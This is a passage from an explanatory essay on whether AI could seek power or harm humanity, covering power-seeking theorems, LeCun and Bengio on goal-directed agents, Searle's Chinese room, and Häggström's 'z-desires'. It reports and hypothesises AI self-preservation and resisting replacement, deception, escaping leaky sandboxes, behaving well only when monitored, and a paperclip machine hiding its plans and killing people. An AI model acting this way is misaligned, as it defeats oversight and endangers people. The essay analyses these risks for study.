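Here *V**(*s*) is the total reward from the best possible plan starting in state *s*, and *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s* now. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*) because power concerns the future. The number *γ*, between 0 and 1, measures how much future rewards count, and E means the average. In the small case, being off has a power of 2, the average of the three rewards. Standing at the door of the room has a power of about 2.7, because the machine can pick the better of A and B.

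The original theorem guaranteed only that at least half of the ways of sharing out the rewards would favour power. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, raised this minimum to three-quarters for one toy problem. They add that in the video game Pac-Man, perhaps only one objective in a million would make it best for the character to die immediately.

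These results answer Pinker's complaint that people who fear AI are projecting male psychology onto machines. In his thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner traces the tendency to symmetries in the environment, and the small case doesn't depend on how the machine thinks or feels. But the proofs assume an agent that always finds the best plan, and they give equal weight to every way of shuffling the rewards, which is not how engineers choose a machine's goals.

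Thorstad challenges this counting argument with an example he calls Dreamland. He replaces the single "off" state with 98 harmless ones, in which the machine does things like counting sheep and which it can never leave. With A and B, there are now 100 states, and the highest reward lies in Dreamland 98 times out of 100. By the same reasoning, most machines would go there and stay. If that is right, we can solve the shutdown problem by offering machines Dreamland. If it is wrong, because a clever machine would see that all 98 states are much the same, then counting states is a poor guide to what the machine will do. Either way, the theorem supports much less than it seemed to.

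Thorstad's other example is an old lady crossing the street. He could help her, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. Most ways of shuffling the values he puts on these outcomes would make him a criminal, but his upbringing didn't shuffle them, so he isn't law-abiding by luck. He expects training to similarly shape the values of a machine that can learn about morality. He told OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine that its only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

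The example of the old lady is a good objection to treating the theorem as a forecast. The test with GPT-4o is a much weaker objection, since a model can give the right answer in a conversation without acting on it when it has a task to finish. Turner and colleagues describe roughly what to expect if training left a machine's goals to chance. Experiments are needed to find out how much better than chance training does.

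Thorstad also points out that avoiding shutdown is a long way from disempowering humanity. Turner and colleagues conjectured that the best plans would usually involve gathering resources at other agents' expense, but they did not prove it.

### What else can anyone predict about an unknown goal?

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow also imagines an agent with randomly chosen desires, but finds less support for Bostrom's view. Such an agent is somewhat biased towards keeping its desires and towards choices that leave less to chance.

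A simple example shows the bias against chance. Suppose an agent can choose outcome A, outcome B, or a coin toss between C and D, and it values each outcome at a random number between 0 and 1. The coin toss is the best option only 29 percent of the time, against about 35 percent each for A and B, because its value is the average of two random numbers, which is less likely to be very high than a single random number.

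Seizing power is usually a gamble. In the draft paper *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow describes two opposing biases. An action that opens up more choices later is part of more possible plans, which makes it more likely that one of them is best. But those plans also leave more to chance, which makes each of them less likely to be best. Gallow has no idea which bias would be stronger in a particular decision. According to Thorstad, he also argues that getting rid of humans might close off options, for instance by leaving fewer agents to interact with.

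Tarsney is more sympathetic to instrumental convergence. He defines power by what an agent can bring about, and shows that an agent with random goals is more likely to choose one position over another if it allows everything the other does and something more. If a position improves the agent's prospects in every direction, as a large sum of money might, the agent is practically certain to choose it. Survival usually counts as more power too, because a surviving agent can act or do nothing, while a destroyed one can only do nothing. The agent may also take some risk to gain power.

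But real choices usually open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can then always predict what an agent with unknown goals will choose. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One path lets the agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other nine equally likely. The other path lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 25 percent, with the other nine sharing the rest equally. The better path depends on what the agent is like:

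| Agent | Expected value of ruling one out | Expected value of raising one |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: nine outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 0.92 |
| Hard to please: one outcome worth 1, nine worth 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

Nobody can say which path gives an agent more useful power without knowing how easily the agent is satisfied. An easily satisfied agent benefits more from protection against the one bad outcome, while one that is hard to satisfy benefits more from a better chance of the one good outcome.

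Tarsney makes an exception for agents that could get nearly absolute power, meaning they could bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Nearly every goal gives an agent reason to seek that much power, unless the agent already has good prospects or would lose a lot by trying. So his results are most worrying for a single system far stronger than everyone else. They predict much less in a world of many competing powers, where a bid for control is dangerous and likely to fail.

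One agent can also have power without making another weak. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so accommodating that any of them could get any topping just by suggesting it, so each has complete power over the pizza. Agents compete for power only when they want different things and won't give way, which is presumably what people fear with AI.

Other philosophers question an earlier step in the reasoning. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler argue that being good at reaching your goals doesn't require you to keep them. If so, Häggström's paperclip machine could give up its goal of making paperclips without being irrational, although a machine that plans ahead might still act to prevent this. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin argues that Bostrom needs an account of what it means to promote a goal,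 and that the existing accounts don't support his conclusion about the danger.

This makes Bostrom's first claim fairly secure, since survival and resources help with most goals. His second claim, about what machines will pursue, depends on how people train them and what opportunities the machines have. Tarsney takes no position on whether training will solve the problem, but he notes that even a 50 percent chance of a power-seeking superintelligence would be more than enough reason to worry.

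### Should AI have goals at all?

In the 2019 thread, LeCun said that until someone had at least the beginnings of a design for an autonomous machine, the debate was like arguing about the sex of angels. By 2026 companies were selling AI agents, and several of these agents had done serious damage. By then, LeCun and Bengio disagreed about whether to give such systems goals.

LeCun thinks AI should have goals and built-in limits. In *A Path to AI*, his 2017 slides, an agent acts to optimise an objective, part of which engineers fix permanently and part of which people can train. In his 2024 slides, he calls for systems that plan their actions to fulfil an objective and are safe "by design, not by fine-tuning." According to the Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*, he argued at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026 that an agent has to predict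 the consequences of its actions, which he thinks language models can't do. His new company is building "world models" to make those predictions.

At the same summit, Bengio proposed a "Scientist AI" that would understand and predict the world without goals or intentions of its own, according to Aktagon's summary, *India AI Impact Summit 2026*. In his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, he compares it to the laws of physics. He argues that these laws don't care about anyone or prefer one state of the world to another, so a good simulation of them would be trustworthy.

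In a post of 11 September 2026, *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio explains why he distrusts goals in AI systems. Companies first train models to imitate human writing, he writes, and then reward them for getting results. Rewards make a system choose actions by their effects. Staying in operation helps it achieve almost any effect, so it can act to preserve itself although nobody gave it that goal. He adds that he uses "seeks" to describe a system's behaviour, as people do when they say that a plant seeks sunlight, and not to claim that the system is conscious.

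Bengio thinks training models to imitate human writing may make the problem worse. That writing is full of people trying to survive and to control their circumstances, and a model that learns from it may pick up the same patterns. This explanation is separate from Omohundro's, and it weakens Pinker's argument that machines won't have such drives because they didn't evolve, since they learn from the writing of people who did. It also means that a model that resists replacement may be imitating a character in a story rather than acting on a conclusion that survival is useful.

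LeCun, by contrast, blamed the companies for the agents' misbehaviour. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he told Forlini (2026) in the interview *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. He said the incidents were entirely preventable and criticised the companies' "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the closed environments that should have contained the agents.

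He may be right that better sandboxes would have prevented them. But Russell had warned about agents that cause harm while doing what someone asked. LeCun answered in 2019 that nobody clever enough to build a very powerful machine would be stupid enough to leave out the safeguards. Now he says many AI companies lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity. Those companies haven't built a superintelligence, so he could still expect them to learn in time, but he can no longer assume they are competent.

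Bengio's proposal does not rely on a perfect objective, at least at first. In the coffee problem, a Scientist AI would only report that pressing the button makes the coffee certain but harms the person, and that leaving the person alone makes the coffee 99 percent likely. It would have no goal that favoured either choice, and a human could decide. The difficulty comes when people want a machine that acts. Fortune (2026) reports that Bengio hopes to build more capable systems on top of the honest predictor, which would help people to audit and constrain them. But a simple program could also query the predictor for the action most likely to deliver the coffee and carry it out. The combined system would have a goal, and it would press the button unless something checked the plan for harm first. The predictor could make that check more reliable because it would have no incentive to hide the harm,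 but people would still have to define harm and make sure that nobody skipped the check to get the coffee sooner.

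## Why did Searle think a malicious machine would have to be conscious?

Searle, who died in 2025, thought that saying a machine "seeks" something, as Bengio does, is a metaphor, like saying that an automatic door knows when to open. In "What Your Computer Can't Know", his 2014 review of books by Bostrom and Floridi, he wrote that fearing a machine that wants us dead makes sense only if the machine can literally want something. He argued that a computer can't have real malice because it isn't conscious. This argument grew out of one he had published in 1980, which was mainly about understanding.

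### The Chinese room

Searle was answering people who thought programs already understood language. Roger Schank's group at Yale had written programs that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt, and he storms out without paying. If you ask people whether he ate the hamburger, they say no, although the story leaves this out. Schank's programs could give the same kind of answer.

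In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) imagined himself doing the computer's job. He sits in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and a set of English rules for choosing which Chinese symbols to pass out in response to those that come in. The rules identify the symbols only by shape. He doesn't know that the symbols coming in are questions and the ones he passes out are answers. In time the rules become so good, and he follows them so well, that nobody outside can distinguish his answers from a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand any Chinese.

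People also hand Searle questions in English, which he understands and answers. From outside, his Chinese and English answers look equally good, so good answers don't prove understanding. A computer running the same program has nothing that Searle lacks, so the program can't be enough to make the computer understand Chinese either.

His target was what he called strong AI, the view that a computer with the right program literally has a mind. He had no quarrel with using computers as tools for studying the mind. Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, put the argument in a more general form:

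1. Programs are purely formal, which means that they handle symbols by shape. (This is syntax.)
2. Minds have contents, because thoughts are about things. (This is semantics.)
3. Syntax is not enough for semantics.
4. Therefore running a program is not enough for having a mind.

Searle used the room to support the third step. He added that he might get bored and decide to read the symbols as chess moves, while someone looking through the window might take them for stock-market predictions. Nothing in the symbols themselves makes any one of these readings right.

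Searle held that machines can think, although people often take him to have said they can't. He regarded humans as biological machines that think, and he left open whether engineers could build a thinking machine out of silicon.

Few arguments in philosophy have provoked as many replies as Searle's Chinese Room. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* reports that the computer scientist Pat Hayes defined cognitive science as the ongoing project of refuting it. Robert Damper complained in 2001 that a program able to pass for a Chinese speaker was science fiction, so the example could teach us nothing. That complaint is out of date now that judges regularly mistake a chatbot for a person. But better chatbots don't refute Searle, because he assumed from the start that the program's answers would be perfect.

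### Could something other than the man understand?

The most common objection, known as the "systems reply", is that the whole system understands Chinese even if the man in the room doesn't. The system includes the rule book and the man's notes, and the man is only one part of it, as a processor is only one part of a computer. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules, do every step in his head and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't know what the Chinese word for hamburger meant.

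Searle's answer assumes that he would understand anything that some part of him understood. The philosopher Jack Copeland doubts this, because parts of our brains solve the equations for catching a cricket ball, even though most cricketers couldn't solve them on paper.

David Cole, another philosopher, argues that if people outside the room ask in Chinese "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?", the answers will fit whatever memories and opinions the program supplies and won't describe Searle. The same program might also answer questions in Korean, with different memories and a denial that the speaker knows any Chinese. If anyone understands these questions, it isn't Searle, so his ignorance of Chinese is no evidence that nobody does.

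Searle thought that replies like this beg the question. The only reason to believe in an extra mind is that the answers are good, and the two sides disagree about whether good answers prove understanding. He was right that nobody had shown that the extra mind exists. But to prove that a program can't produce understanding, as he had set out to do, he needed to show that the extra mind doesn't exist, and the room doesn't settle whether it does.

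### Symbols connected to the world

Another objection is that the man can't learn what the symbols mean because he has no contact with the things they stand for. Most of us know what a hamburger is because we have seen or eaten one. The "robot reply" therefore puts the computer in a body with cameras and arms, so that it can learn as a child does. Searle responded by imagining himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives now come from a camera, and some of those he sends out move the robot's arms, but he doesn't know this, and to him they are still only squiggles. He also noted that by saying a mind needs the right connections to the world, his opponents had conceded his point that a program alone is not enough.

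Searle was right that a man with a rule book is the wrong sort of link between a symbol and a hamburger, but his argument doesn't work against a computer that has the right links. The philosopher Jerry Fodor accepted Searle's point about the man but objected that it doesn't make every other link wrong. He admitted that nobody knew which links were right.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two main theories of how a state gets its meaning. On one, meaning comes from a state's connections to other states in the same system. A state of a computer might mean "kiwi" because it is linked to the states for "bird" and "flightless" in a vast network. On the other, a state means "kiwi" if it has the right causal connection to actual kiwis. Neither theory requires the system to have neurons or to be aware of its own states. If either is right, a computer could have states that are about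 people. Such a state might form part of a desire if it also guided the computer's behaviour.

Fred Dretske's theory is stricter. He compared the apparent beliefs of most machines to counterfeit money, which may look perfect but has the wrong history. He thought real beliefs come from natural selection or learning. Schank's programs would fail this test because people wrote them by hand, but a machine that learned in the right way might pass. The theory is therefore more favourable to AI now that engineers train their systems.

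Searle accepted none of these theories. He went on treating meaning as something subjective, bound up with consciousness.

### Replacing a brain bit by bit

Suppose instead that the program simulates every nerve firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. In reply, Searle imagined a man who opens and closes valves in an enormous set of water pipes arranged like the speaker's neurons. The right answers come out, but Searle thought it obvious that neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese.

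The water-pipe example is weaker than the original Chinese room. In the room, Searle can say from his own experience that he doesn't understand. We have no such first-hand report for the pipes, only a strong feeling that plumbing doesn't think. We might feel the same about a brain if it were big enough to walk around in. The philosopher Gottfried Leibniz imagined a thinking machine the size of a mill, and said a visitor would find only parts pushing one another.

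The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn imagined surgeons gradually replacing your neurons with chips, each of which responds to every signal just as the old neuron did. You would keep talking exactly as you do now, but Pylyshyn wrote that, on Searle's view, you would eventually stop meaning anything by it. It is hard to say when this would happen or how you could notice, since you would go on insisting that you felt fine. The philosopher David Chalmers uses cases like this to argue that if a brain is conscious, a chip-based copy of it probably is too.

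Searle would ask whether the chips duplicate what neurons do or merely simulate it. A computer simulation of a stomach can be accurate in every detail and still not digest a pizza. Likewise, chips that copied only the neurons' signals might leave out whatever makes a brain conscious. But simulation and duplication can be hard to separate, since people with artificial legs really do walk. Chalmers argues that a copy counts as the real thing when the relevant property depends only on how the parts are organised. Digestion depends on more than that, but nobody knows whether consciousness does. Gradual replacement is therefore a difficulty for Searle's position, but doesn't refute it.

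### From understanding Chinese to wanting people dead

Searle connects malice to consciousness through intentionality, the property of being about something. A desire to kill people has this property because it is about people.

Searle distinguished original intentionality from derived intentionality. If you believe that it is raining, your belief is about the rain whether or not anyone else knows you have it. The written sentence "It is raining" gets its meaning from its readers. Searle thought that everything in a computer has only derived intentionality, like the written sentence.

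He also thought that original intentionality must be conscious, or at least able to become so. You still believe that Paris is in France when you are asleep, because the belief can come to mind when you wake. A state that could never come to mind would not be a belief or a desire. If this is right, a machine that can't be conscious can't want anything, and so can't want to hurt us.

The Chinese room doesn't support this step. By 2010 Searle was describing it as proof that running a program is not sufficient for "consciousness or intentionality". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the original argument was about understanding and doesn't directly support the wider conclusion. That criticism is a little unfair about intentionality, which Searle's 1980 paper discusses at length, but it is right about consciousness. The man in the room is conscious and doesn't understand Chinese,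 so if anything the example shows that consciousness is not enough for understanding. It gives no reason to think that understanding, or wanting something, requires consciousness.

The encyclopedia also suggests that a program might understand language without being conscious, or that a sophisticated robot might be about as conscious as a dog, with beliefs and desires, without understanding any language. Such a robot could still want to hurt someone.

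Searle openly linked thought to consciousness. When Almond (2009) asked him in an interview whether a computer can think, he took "thinking" to mean conscious thought. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* quotes him as writing in 1992 that the mind consists of conscious experiences "right down to the ground." He regarded this as common sense. The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought Searle had confused having a meaningful state with being aware of having it.

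Searle's view also makes it hard to explain why understanding evolved. Natural selection can favour only what affects how animals behave. Searle said that a system could behave exactly as if it understood while understanding nothing. If so, selection couldn't favour real understanding over the imitation. Perhaps he could reply that consciousness is how brains happen to produce intelligent behaviour, and that no other way evolved. But then he would be admitting that intelligent behaviour doesn't in principle require consciousness.

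### Is computation only in the eye of the beholder?

In the 1990s Searle added a more radical argument, that computation is "observer-relative". He used this term for features that depend on how people treat or interpret a thing. A banknote, for example, is money only because people treat it as money. *What Your Computer Can't Know* repeats the point in a passage quoted in *Searle almost blows it on computational intelligence, almost, but not quite* (2017). Searle argues there that a person adding two and two really adds, while a pocket calculator only undergoes electrical changes that we interpret as adding.

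The Chinese room was meant to show that computation can't produce a mind by itself. The new argument, as the philosopher John Preston reconstructs it, is that computation depends on how an observer interprets the machine and isn't one of its physical features. Searle even said that, under some interpretation, the molecules in a wall are running WordStar, an early word-processing program. On this argument, a mind can't consist of computation, because the content of a mental state doesn't depend on an observer.

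The wall is a bad example because, as Ned Block and Chalmers point out, a real computer would have done something different if its input had been different. Nobody can type a sum into a wall, but a working calculator shows 5 if you press 2 + 3 instead of 2 + 2, and it does so however we choose to describe it.

Even if "computer" were only a label, that wouldn't show that a machine had no mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy imagines someone who reads a light square of bread as 0 and a dark one as 1, and so describes a toaster as a device that rewrites 0s as 1s. The toaster browns the bread whether or not anyone describes it that way. Searle accepted that the electrical changes in a calculator are real whatever anyone thinks of them, that we can describe brains as computers, and that brains think. *Searle almost blows it* has a good case for calling his point a semantic quibble, since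 it leaves open whether circuits like those in computers could produce consciousness.

### The argument of 2014

*What Your Computer Can't Know* is behind a paywall, but MIRI, Hibbard and Häggström, in *Does the 'Chinese room' argument preclude a robot uprising?*, quote its main passages on superintelligence. They contain the following argument:

1. If we fear that a maliciously motivated superintelligence will destroy us, we need to ask whether its malicious motivation would be real.
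2. Real motivation requires consciousness.
3. Running a program does not produce consciousness.
4. Therefore computers have no real motivation, and they will not set out on their own to destroy us.

Searle wrote that superintelligent computers would have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency." He argued that people design them to behave as if they had a psychology, but that nothing psychological is behind the behaviour.

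The conclusion doesn't follow, even if the three premises are true. The Chinese room is about what a program can do by itself, but a working computer is also a physical object. In 1990 Searle remarked that his own computers gave off heat and made a humming noise, and asked whether there was any logically compelling reason why they couldn't give off consciousness too. He answered "No." He thought the idea scientifically "out of the question", but said that the Chinese room wasn't supposed to refute it. In a letter to The New York Review of Books about an article from the same year, he also denied believing that a computer can't be conscious because it is made of transistors.

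So Searle also needs the premise that nothing else about a computer makes it conscious. This may well be true, and few people in 2014 would have disputed it. But it is a claim about physics and biology, which no thought experiment about Chinese symbols can establish.

Levine, in *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords*, offers some support for it. He asks why a mouse is conscious when his MacBook Air isn't, if consciousness comes from advanced information processing. That is a fair question for anyone who thinks that enough processing of any kind produces consciousness. But a laptop is more advanced than a mouse only at some things. A mouse can find food while avoiding cats, which no laptop could do in 2014. Searle's review made a similar comparison between human thinking and a spell-checking program. A commenter in *Searle vs Bostrom crucial considerations for EA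 AI work* objects that a difference between people and spell-checkers doesn't show that no computer could ever have motives.

Searle was confident in his conclusion, but he made two concessions. He agreed that behaviour is all that matters for many purposes, and asked who cares whether a computer is conscious if it can fly planes, drive cars and win at chess. He also found it easy to imagine a conscious person programming robots to kill every human they could recognise, so his reassurance applied only to computers acting "all by themselves".

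Searle conceded that people might one day build an artificial brain. An artificial heart really pumps blood, though it contains no muscle, while a computer model of a heart does not. Searle thought an artificial brain might likewise be made of some quite different material, as long as it actually caused consciousness. Nobody knew how much of the brain's chemistry it would have to reproduce. Such a machine could have real desires, and his argument does not rule out malicious ones. His reason not to fear computers therefore does not cover every possible superintelligence.

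Ned O'Gorman, who teaches communication at the University of Illinois, questions the comparison with hearts in The Hedgehog Review (2014). He asks whether an artificial heart can skip a beat in a moment of terror, or grow stronger with exercise. If it can't, it duplicates a real heart in only one respect, though a very important one. Similarly, what we want or fear from a machine determines how much of a brain it must duplicate. Searle was interested in whether the machine would have a mind, but Häggström notes that he had admitted that a program on a silicon chip might in principle reproduce everything a brain does outwardly. That might be enough for someone worried about survival.

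Bostrom had anticipated the objection in a note that MIRI quotes. He wrote that, contrary to Searle's view, a superintelligent machine could have "true intentionality", but that this seemed irrelevant to his book. Searle doesn't mention the note in his review.

### The quarrel with Floridi

Searle's review also wrongly attacked Floridi as a believer in thinking machines. In a letter printed in The New York Review of Books, Floridi called the review "astonishingly shallow and misguided" and repeated that computers can't think, but that what they can do without thinking still matters. He complained in 2015 that if you try to explain this to an AItheist like Searle, "he will crucify you together with all the other Singularitarians".

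Searle's printed answer is about information and doesn't address Floridi's statement that computers can't think. Searle believed that information exists only in conscious minds or in things that conscious minds interpret, such as books and temperature gauges. He accused Floridi of making information the basis of reality, and quoted Floridi's book: "what is real is informational and what is informational is real." Floridi had replied that he doesn't know what the world is like in itself, and claims only that we now understand it in terms of information, for example when we think of DNA as a code. Searle called this trivial, because every way of understanding the world gives us information about it.

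Searle and Floridi each had a point about the book. The sentence Searle quoted describes what follows "once we interpret" reality in terms of information, so it is more cautious than he made it sound. But it still looks like a claim about what is real, and Floridi didn't explain it in his letter.

Floridi made a better point about Searle's division between what depends on observers and what doesn't. He wrote that whether something is food depends on both the substance and the animal that eats it, yet sand is never food. He thought that the information in a train timetable similarly depends on the message and the person who receives it. The same could be true of computation. Someone may have to interpret a calculator's display, but the calculator must also work in the right way, which a wall doesn't. The philosopher Colin McGinn sided with Searle and told The New York Review of Books that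 Searle's review had exposed confusions in an enormous amount of talk about information and computation.

The two men agreed more about the future of machines. According to *Intelligence in the time of the bullshit*, a report in the Norwegian newspaper Ny Tid from a conference where both spoke, they agreed that people could in theory build a thinking, conscious machine. They also agreed that this was a long way off, because we would first have to understand how our own brains create consciousness. It isn't obvious that we would need this understanding, since evolution produced conscious brains without it.

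## If a machine feels nothing, is it therefore harmless?

Searle argued that no computer feels anything, whatever program it runs, and concluded that computers would never set out on their own to destroy us. That conclusion also assumes that a machine without feelings poses no danger. Someone can accept everything else he said about computers and still reject that assumption.

### Desires that nobody feels

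Häggström rejects the idea that a machine that feels nothing is therefore harmless. The Chinese room doesn't convince him, but he accepts it for the sake of argument and starts from Searle's admission that a program might copy a brain's outward behaviour. If Searle is right, such a copy of one woman's brain would have no beliefs or desires. Yet something inside it must make it behave exactly as if it had them, and must correspond to whatever her neurons do when she believes or wants something. Häggström calls these structures "z-beliefs" and "z-desires". The "z" is short for "zombie", which philosophers use to mean a being that behaves like a person but has no experiences.

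People keep forming new desires. The woman might start to want Manchester United to win the league, or humanity to be wiped out. A copy that reproduces her behaviour must be able to form the matching z-desire and act on it as she would. Searle could avoid this conclusion only by withdrawing his admission that such a copy is possible.

Brain copies are still science fiction, so Häggström adds a more ordinary example. A strong chess program looks ahead along a line of moves and scores the resulting position using many parameters. It tunes these by playing many fast games against versions of itself and favouring the values that seem to win. This can leave it with preferences that nobody gave it. It might score a position highly when a certain pawn formation is combined with two rooks on the c-file, one of the board's eight columns. It will then tend to move both rooks there. In Häggström's terms,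 it has formed a z-desire to double its rooks on the c-file, which serves its z-desire to win.

Even if a chess program feels nothing and has only a "z-desire" about its rooks, its opponent still has to deal with them. Häggström applies this to Bostrom's paperclip machine, which predicts that people will try to stop it. If a chess program can form an unplanned z-desire about rooks, he asks why this machine couldn't form one to wipe out humanity.

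Lacking consciousness would not by itself make a machine harmless, though other limits could. A chess program can move only chess pieces, and its score depends only on what happens on the board. A dangerous machine would have to plan in the world at large, have a goal that people obstruct, and have the means to remove them. The existence of chess programs doesn't show that anyone will build such a machine.

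It does refute the idea that a machine without feelings can do only what its designers had in mind. The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden relied on this idea when she argued in The British Academy's *Thinking intelligently about artificial intelligence* that robots won't take over: "They don't want anything, they do what they are designed to do." She may be right about the first part, but the chess program's designers built it to win and didn't design it to favour the c-file. That preference came out of the tuning.

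Boden also argued in a lecture that robots won't take over because they don't care what happens. Conscious Entities' *meh bots* (2018) agrees that no computer of the time had anything like human motives, but argues that she never convincingly explains why human motives are special or why computers can't have them. A simpler objection is that chess programs win without caring whether they do.

### What "motivation" means

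Much of this dispute comes from two meanings of "motivation". One is a felt wish, such as a thirsty person's longing for water. The other is a functional desire, an internal state that steers behaviour towards an outcome as a felt wish would, whether or not the system feels anything. Häggström's z-desires are functional desires.

| | If motivation is a felt wish | If motivation is a functional desire |
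|---|---|---|
| Does an unconscious computer lack it? | Yes | No, as the chess program shows |
| Must a machine have it to work towards our destruction? | No, a functional desire is enough | Yes |

Searle's argument works only if computers can't have motivation and a machine needs motivation, in the same sense of the word, to plan our deaths. If motivation is a felt wish, he can conclude that no unconscious computer will ever hate us, but a machine doesn't have to hate us to plan our deaths. A machine does need motivation in the sense of a functional desire to do that, but computers can have functional desires.

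Dennett had a practical reason for talking about the desires of machines. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he described a way of predicting what something will do by assuming that it has certain beliefs and desires, then asking what it would be sensible for it to do given those. A chess computer was one of his standard examples. You could in theory predict its next move from the electrical state of its circuits, or by working through its program line by line, but either method would take too long to be useful. It is much quicker to assume that the computer wants to win and knows where the pieces are, and then look for its best move.

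Dennett went further and claimed that anything whose behaviour we can reliably predict in this way really has beliefs and desires. Searle thought this confused having a mind with behaving as if one had a mind. They never settled the matter, but someone who only wants to know what a machine will do can use Dennett's method without accepting his theory of what a desire is.

Predicting a system's behaviour from its goals doesn't always work. Nobody would have predicted the behaviour of Knight Capital's faulty router this way, because the router wasn't adjusting its actions to reach any outcome. The method works better the more a system plans, and Bostrom is worried about systems that plan.

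Bostrom set intentionality aside, and MIRI quotes him as calling his definition of superintelligence "noncommittal regarding qualia", the felt qualities of experience. MIRI adds that his argument stays the same whether we describe a chess program as having "beliefs" and "plans" or rephrase everything without those words.

### Did Deep Blue play chess?

Searle also applied his view to chess. In a passage MIRI quotes, he argued that Kasparov could play and win only because he was conscious that he was playing chess, and conscious of a thousand other things, such as a knight threatening his queen. Deep Blue wasn't conscious of anything, so in Searle's view it didn't literally play chess.

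Kasparov lost his 1997 match against Deep Blue by 3.5 points to 2.5. *Into the Deep Blue Yonder* describes how people consoled themselves by calling the match no more interesting than a contest between a pole-vaulter and a helicopter. The comparison is good, but it isn't very consoling. If you had built a high wall to keep intruders out, you would be foolish to ignore helicopters just because they can't vault.

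Perhaps "play" is a word like "vault", which describes how someone does a thing as well as the result. "Murder" certainly is, since it requires intent, but "kill" isn't, because a falling rock can kill someone. So Searle could be right that Deep Blue never played chess and that no computer could ever murder anyone, but that wouldn't show that a computer couldn't kill everyone.

Hibbard made the same point about behaviour in his 2014 comment, objecting to a passage in which Searle says that what matters are "the inner mental processes, not the external behavior." Hibbard is right that danger depends on behaviour, though his objection is a little unfair, because Searle was discussing how to build an artificial brain, which does require getting the inner processes right. Hibbard imagined computers that run the entire world economy and keep every human constant company. Without any malice, such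 a computer might delude itself about what it observes, or secure people's approval by changing the people. He expected the humans in charge to be careless about these dangers because they would be competing with one another.

In *AI Consciousness and Existential Risk* (2025), the neuroscientist VanRullen quotes a thought experiment by Russell. You study a program and discover that running it will destroy humanity. You are then told that the program will be conscious when it runs. Russell says this should make no difference to your prediction, and he is obviously right.

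But Russell's example assumes that you already know what the program will do. Nobody can predict a modern AI system's behaviour by reading its code, so whether the system is conscious might be a clue. Searle's argument is reassuring only if a lack of consciousness suggests that a machine is safe, and he gives no reason to think it does. MIRI compares the problem to dealing with bears. People can predict fairly well what a bear will do, and keep out of its way, without first deciding whether bears are conscious.

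Rendall and colleagues call it a "common misconception" that misaligned AI could be a threat only if it were conscious. They point out that companies train AI systems to behave in increasingly complex strategic ways, whether or not the systems consciously strategise. Their claim is about consciousness as subjective experience, but philosophers also speak of "access consciousness", which a system has if the information it takes in is available to guide its reasoning and actions. A machine without access consciousness couldn't plan a takeover, because nothing it registered would affect what it did. But VanRullen thinks that most recent AI systems trivially have something like it, because the results of some of their computations feed into others. On his view, if danger requires only this kind of consciousness, most recent AI systems already meet the requirement.

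The word "awareness" causes similar confusion. Researchers say that a model has "situational awareness" if it can report facts about itself, recognise its circumstances and adjust its behaviour to them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) explains that this definition does not cover inner experience. An unconscious system could still be dangerous if it could work out when people were monitoring it and behave well only then.

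### What can be said for Searle?

Searle may have claimed only that a computer can't intend our destruction, a narrower claim than his critics suppose, since he wrote about computers "intentionally setting out on their own to destroy us". He accepted that a person could program robots to kill, and nothing in his argument rules out accidents. If this is all he meant, he is consistent and may well be right.

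If every harm a machine does must be either misuse or an accident, "accident" has to cover too much. Suppose the paperclip machine foresees that people will switch it off, hides its plans from them and kills them. This isn't misuse, because no human wanted it to happen. On Searle's view the machine didn't intend it either, so it must be an accident, like a gas leak. But unlike a gas leak, a machine that plans might look for ways to avoid detection, so engineers would have to guard against it much as they would against an enemy, whatever they thought about its inner life. It is also hard to believe that Searle meant to offer so little comfort. The Hedgehog Review, which was sympathetic to him, took his message to be that we need not fear such computers.

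Intention matters more in deciding who is to blame. If a computer can't intend anything, it can't be guilty of anything, and a human or a company has to answer for what it does. Regulators already treat simple machines this way. When Knight Capital's router malfunctioned, the SEC fined the company. Searle's view would therefore be useful against a company that blamed its AI for a decision.

If a machine cannot be blamed because it feels nothing, a court will not always know whom to blame instead. Someone who programs a robot to kill is a murderer, and a firm that carelessly installs faulty code is negligent. But if a system forms a functional desire that its makers neither chose nor could have foreseen, it is harder to say what they did wrong, except that they built it at all. Blame is also poor protection against a catastrophe, because it comes after the event and there might be no survivors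 to assign it.

### Could consciousness matter indirectly?

VanRullen thinks that intelligence and consciousness are separate, and that the danger depends on intelligence. He imagines a magic word that makes an AI conscious but no cleverer. The AI would be no better at defeating us than before. But he describes two ways consciousness could affect the danger indirectly.

Consciousness might be necessary for some abilities. Scientists have suggested that in brains it helps with general reasoning, forming concepts and monitoring one's own thinking, all of which a superintelligence would need. If a system can't have these abilities without consciousness, companies that only make their present systems bigger will eventually stop making progress. They would have to build conscious machines, intentionally or not, to get any further. VanRullen calls this possibility "conscious supremacy", a term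 borrowed from Ken Mogi. Mogi based it on "quantum supremacy", the idea that quantum computers can do things ordinary ones can't.

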